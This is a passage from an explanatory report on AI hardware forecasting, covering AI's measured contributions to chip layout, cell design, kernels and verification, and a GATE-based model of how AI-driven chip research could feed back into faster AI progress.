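Simple trends still have advantages. GPUs and TPUs account for nearly all spending on AI chips, so even a large gain in another design would hardly change the total at first. The critics themselves expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028. The trend in performance per dollar also continued through the introduction of matrix units and two moves to shorter number formats. Separate models for five or six designs would require many more guesses, and a single bad guess spoiled Cotra's forecast.

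For now, forecasters would probably do best to keep the FLOP/s trend for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and use measured throughput for inference. They could then add a new design once it reaches a few per cent of the market.

### What AI already does in chip design

Designers describe a chip's behaviour in code, then convert the code into circuits, arrange the circuits on the silicon and check the result. Programmers write kernels, the short programs that perform each operation on the finished chip. AI now contributes to each of these steps, though the measured gains vary widely.

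The largest saving is in the routine task of redrawing the library of standard cells for each new manufacturing process. Chip designers build circuits from these cells, such as AND gates. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that the job used to take eight people about ten months. Nvidia's NVCell program now does it overnight on one GPU, and its cells match or beat the human designs in size, power and delay.

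AI has also improved the layout of larger blocks. Google says its AlphaChip system shortened the wires in blocks of one TPU by an average of 6.2 per cent compared with its engineers' layouts. Since wires account for up to half of a chip's energy losses, this might save about 3 per cent of the energy those blocks use. Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than commercial layout software.

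In 2025, Google DeepMind reported results from AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to code and tests which ones work. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google then included the circuit in the design of a future TPU. It also made one of the kernels for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by only 1 per cent because that kernel took up about a twentieth of the time.

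Verification seems harder to automate. Engineers must show that a circuit behaves correctly in every situation, and a missed error can delay the chip by months while the factory makes a corrected version. When Nvidia researchers tested language models in 2025, the best solved no more than 34 per cent of a set of circuit-coding problems at the first attempt, and verification tasks were among the most difficult. Current models are much better at programming, so that figure is probably out of date.

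AI has also designed whole processors, though not competitive AI accelerators. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an automatically designed processor core that performs similarly to Arm's Cortex-A53, a 2012 phone core. Investors expect more, and have put $335 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a startup founded by two of AlphaChip's creators to automate the entire design process.

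### A feedback loop through chips

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or the factories and robots that produce chips. Forethought concludes that the two hardware loops would start more slowly than the software loop but could eventually become very fast.

GATE's equation for hardware research gives a rough idea of how strong the chip-technology loop could be:

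growth rate of performance per dollar ∝ R^λ × H^(−φ)

R is the amount of research and H is the performance per dollar already achieved. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ reflects the growing difficulty of finding improvements. GATE sets φ to 0.077. It starts with a λ of 0.4 for the number of researchers and lowers it to 0.14 for research spending, because more money doesn't buy proportionally more useful work.

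The table applies these values and includes the slowdown as chips approach GATE's ceiling.

| Research effort | Initial speed of progress | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 1 | 10.3 |
| Ten times the spending | 1.4 times | 7.4 |
| Ten times as many researchers | 2.5 times | 4.1 |
| 100 times as many researchers | 6.3 times | 1.6 |

Historically, each doubling of research effort has produced roughly 5.2 doublings of performance per dollar (0.4 divided by 0.077). GATE uses only 1.25 for software. If AI systems did the research, better chips could run more of them, and those systems could then design still better chips. This loop would speed up as long as each doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of performance per dollar, and the historical figure for chips is well above that.

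The calculation probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen. GATE's value of 0.4 comes from a study of the chess program Stockfish, whose developers can test an idea in minutes. Chip researchers often have to make a physical sample to test an idea, and 100 times as many researchers would not have 100 times as many factories.

Manufacturing adds further delays. A better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can run on every existing chip as soon as it is ready. GATE cites a study of 635 chip factories that found construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years on average, depending on the region. If a new design needs different equipment, the makers of that equipment have to expand first.

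Faster design alone would give only a one-time gain in performance per dollar. Google's chief scientist expects AI to cut the design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. If the whole path to volume production takes 30 months, cutting design to one month would bring the chip out 17 months earlier. At the recent rate of improvement, that is a 1.8-fold gain. For chips to keep improving faster, AI would also have to find better ideas at a faster rate.

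Dean assumed a small effect in the near term. In his forecast, AI-assisted design raises performance per unit of silicon by 9 per cent for the average chip made in 2027, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, mainly through chips specialised for inference.

### Which designs AI could bring forward

Chips with a built-in model would gain the most from automated design, because each model needs a new version of the chip. If AI cut Taalas's assumed design cost from $30 million to $3 million, the company could break even within a year on 560 chips instead of 5,600, assuming it competes with newer GPUs running full batches. The real saving would be smaller, since AI can't eliminate the cost of masks and test chips.

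Wafer-scale machines could gain from better software, though software can't add SRAM to the wafer. AI systems that write kernels could find more improvements like the shorter data paths that He and colleagues used to speed up decode, and would make it easier for customers to move their programs over from Nvidia's GPUs.

AI might find better digital corrections for errors in analogue chips, but reducing the noise and drift of their memory devices requires experiments with materials. Optical processors have a similar problem with light losses and the size of their parts.

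At first, AI would probably help least with optical links and with memory stacked on processors. Engineers already know how to design both, but they still need reliable lasers, ways to remove heat, and factories that can join the parts cheaply in large numbers.
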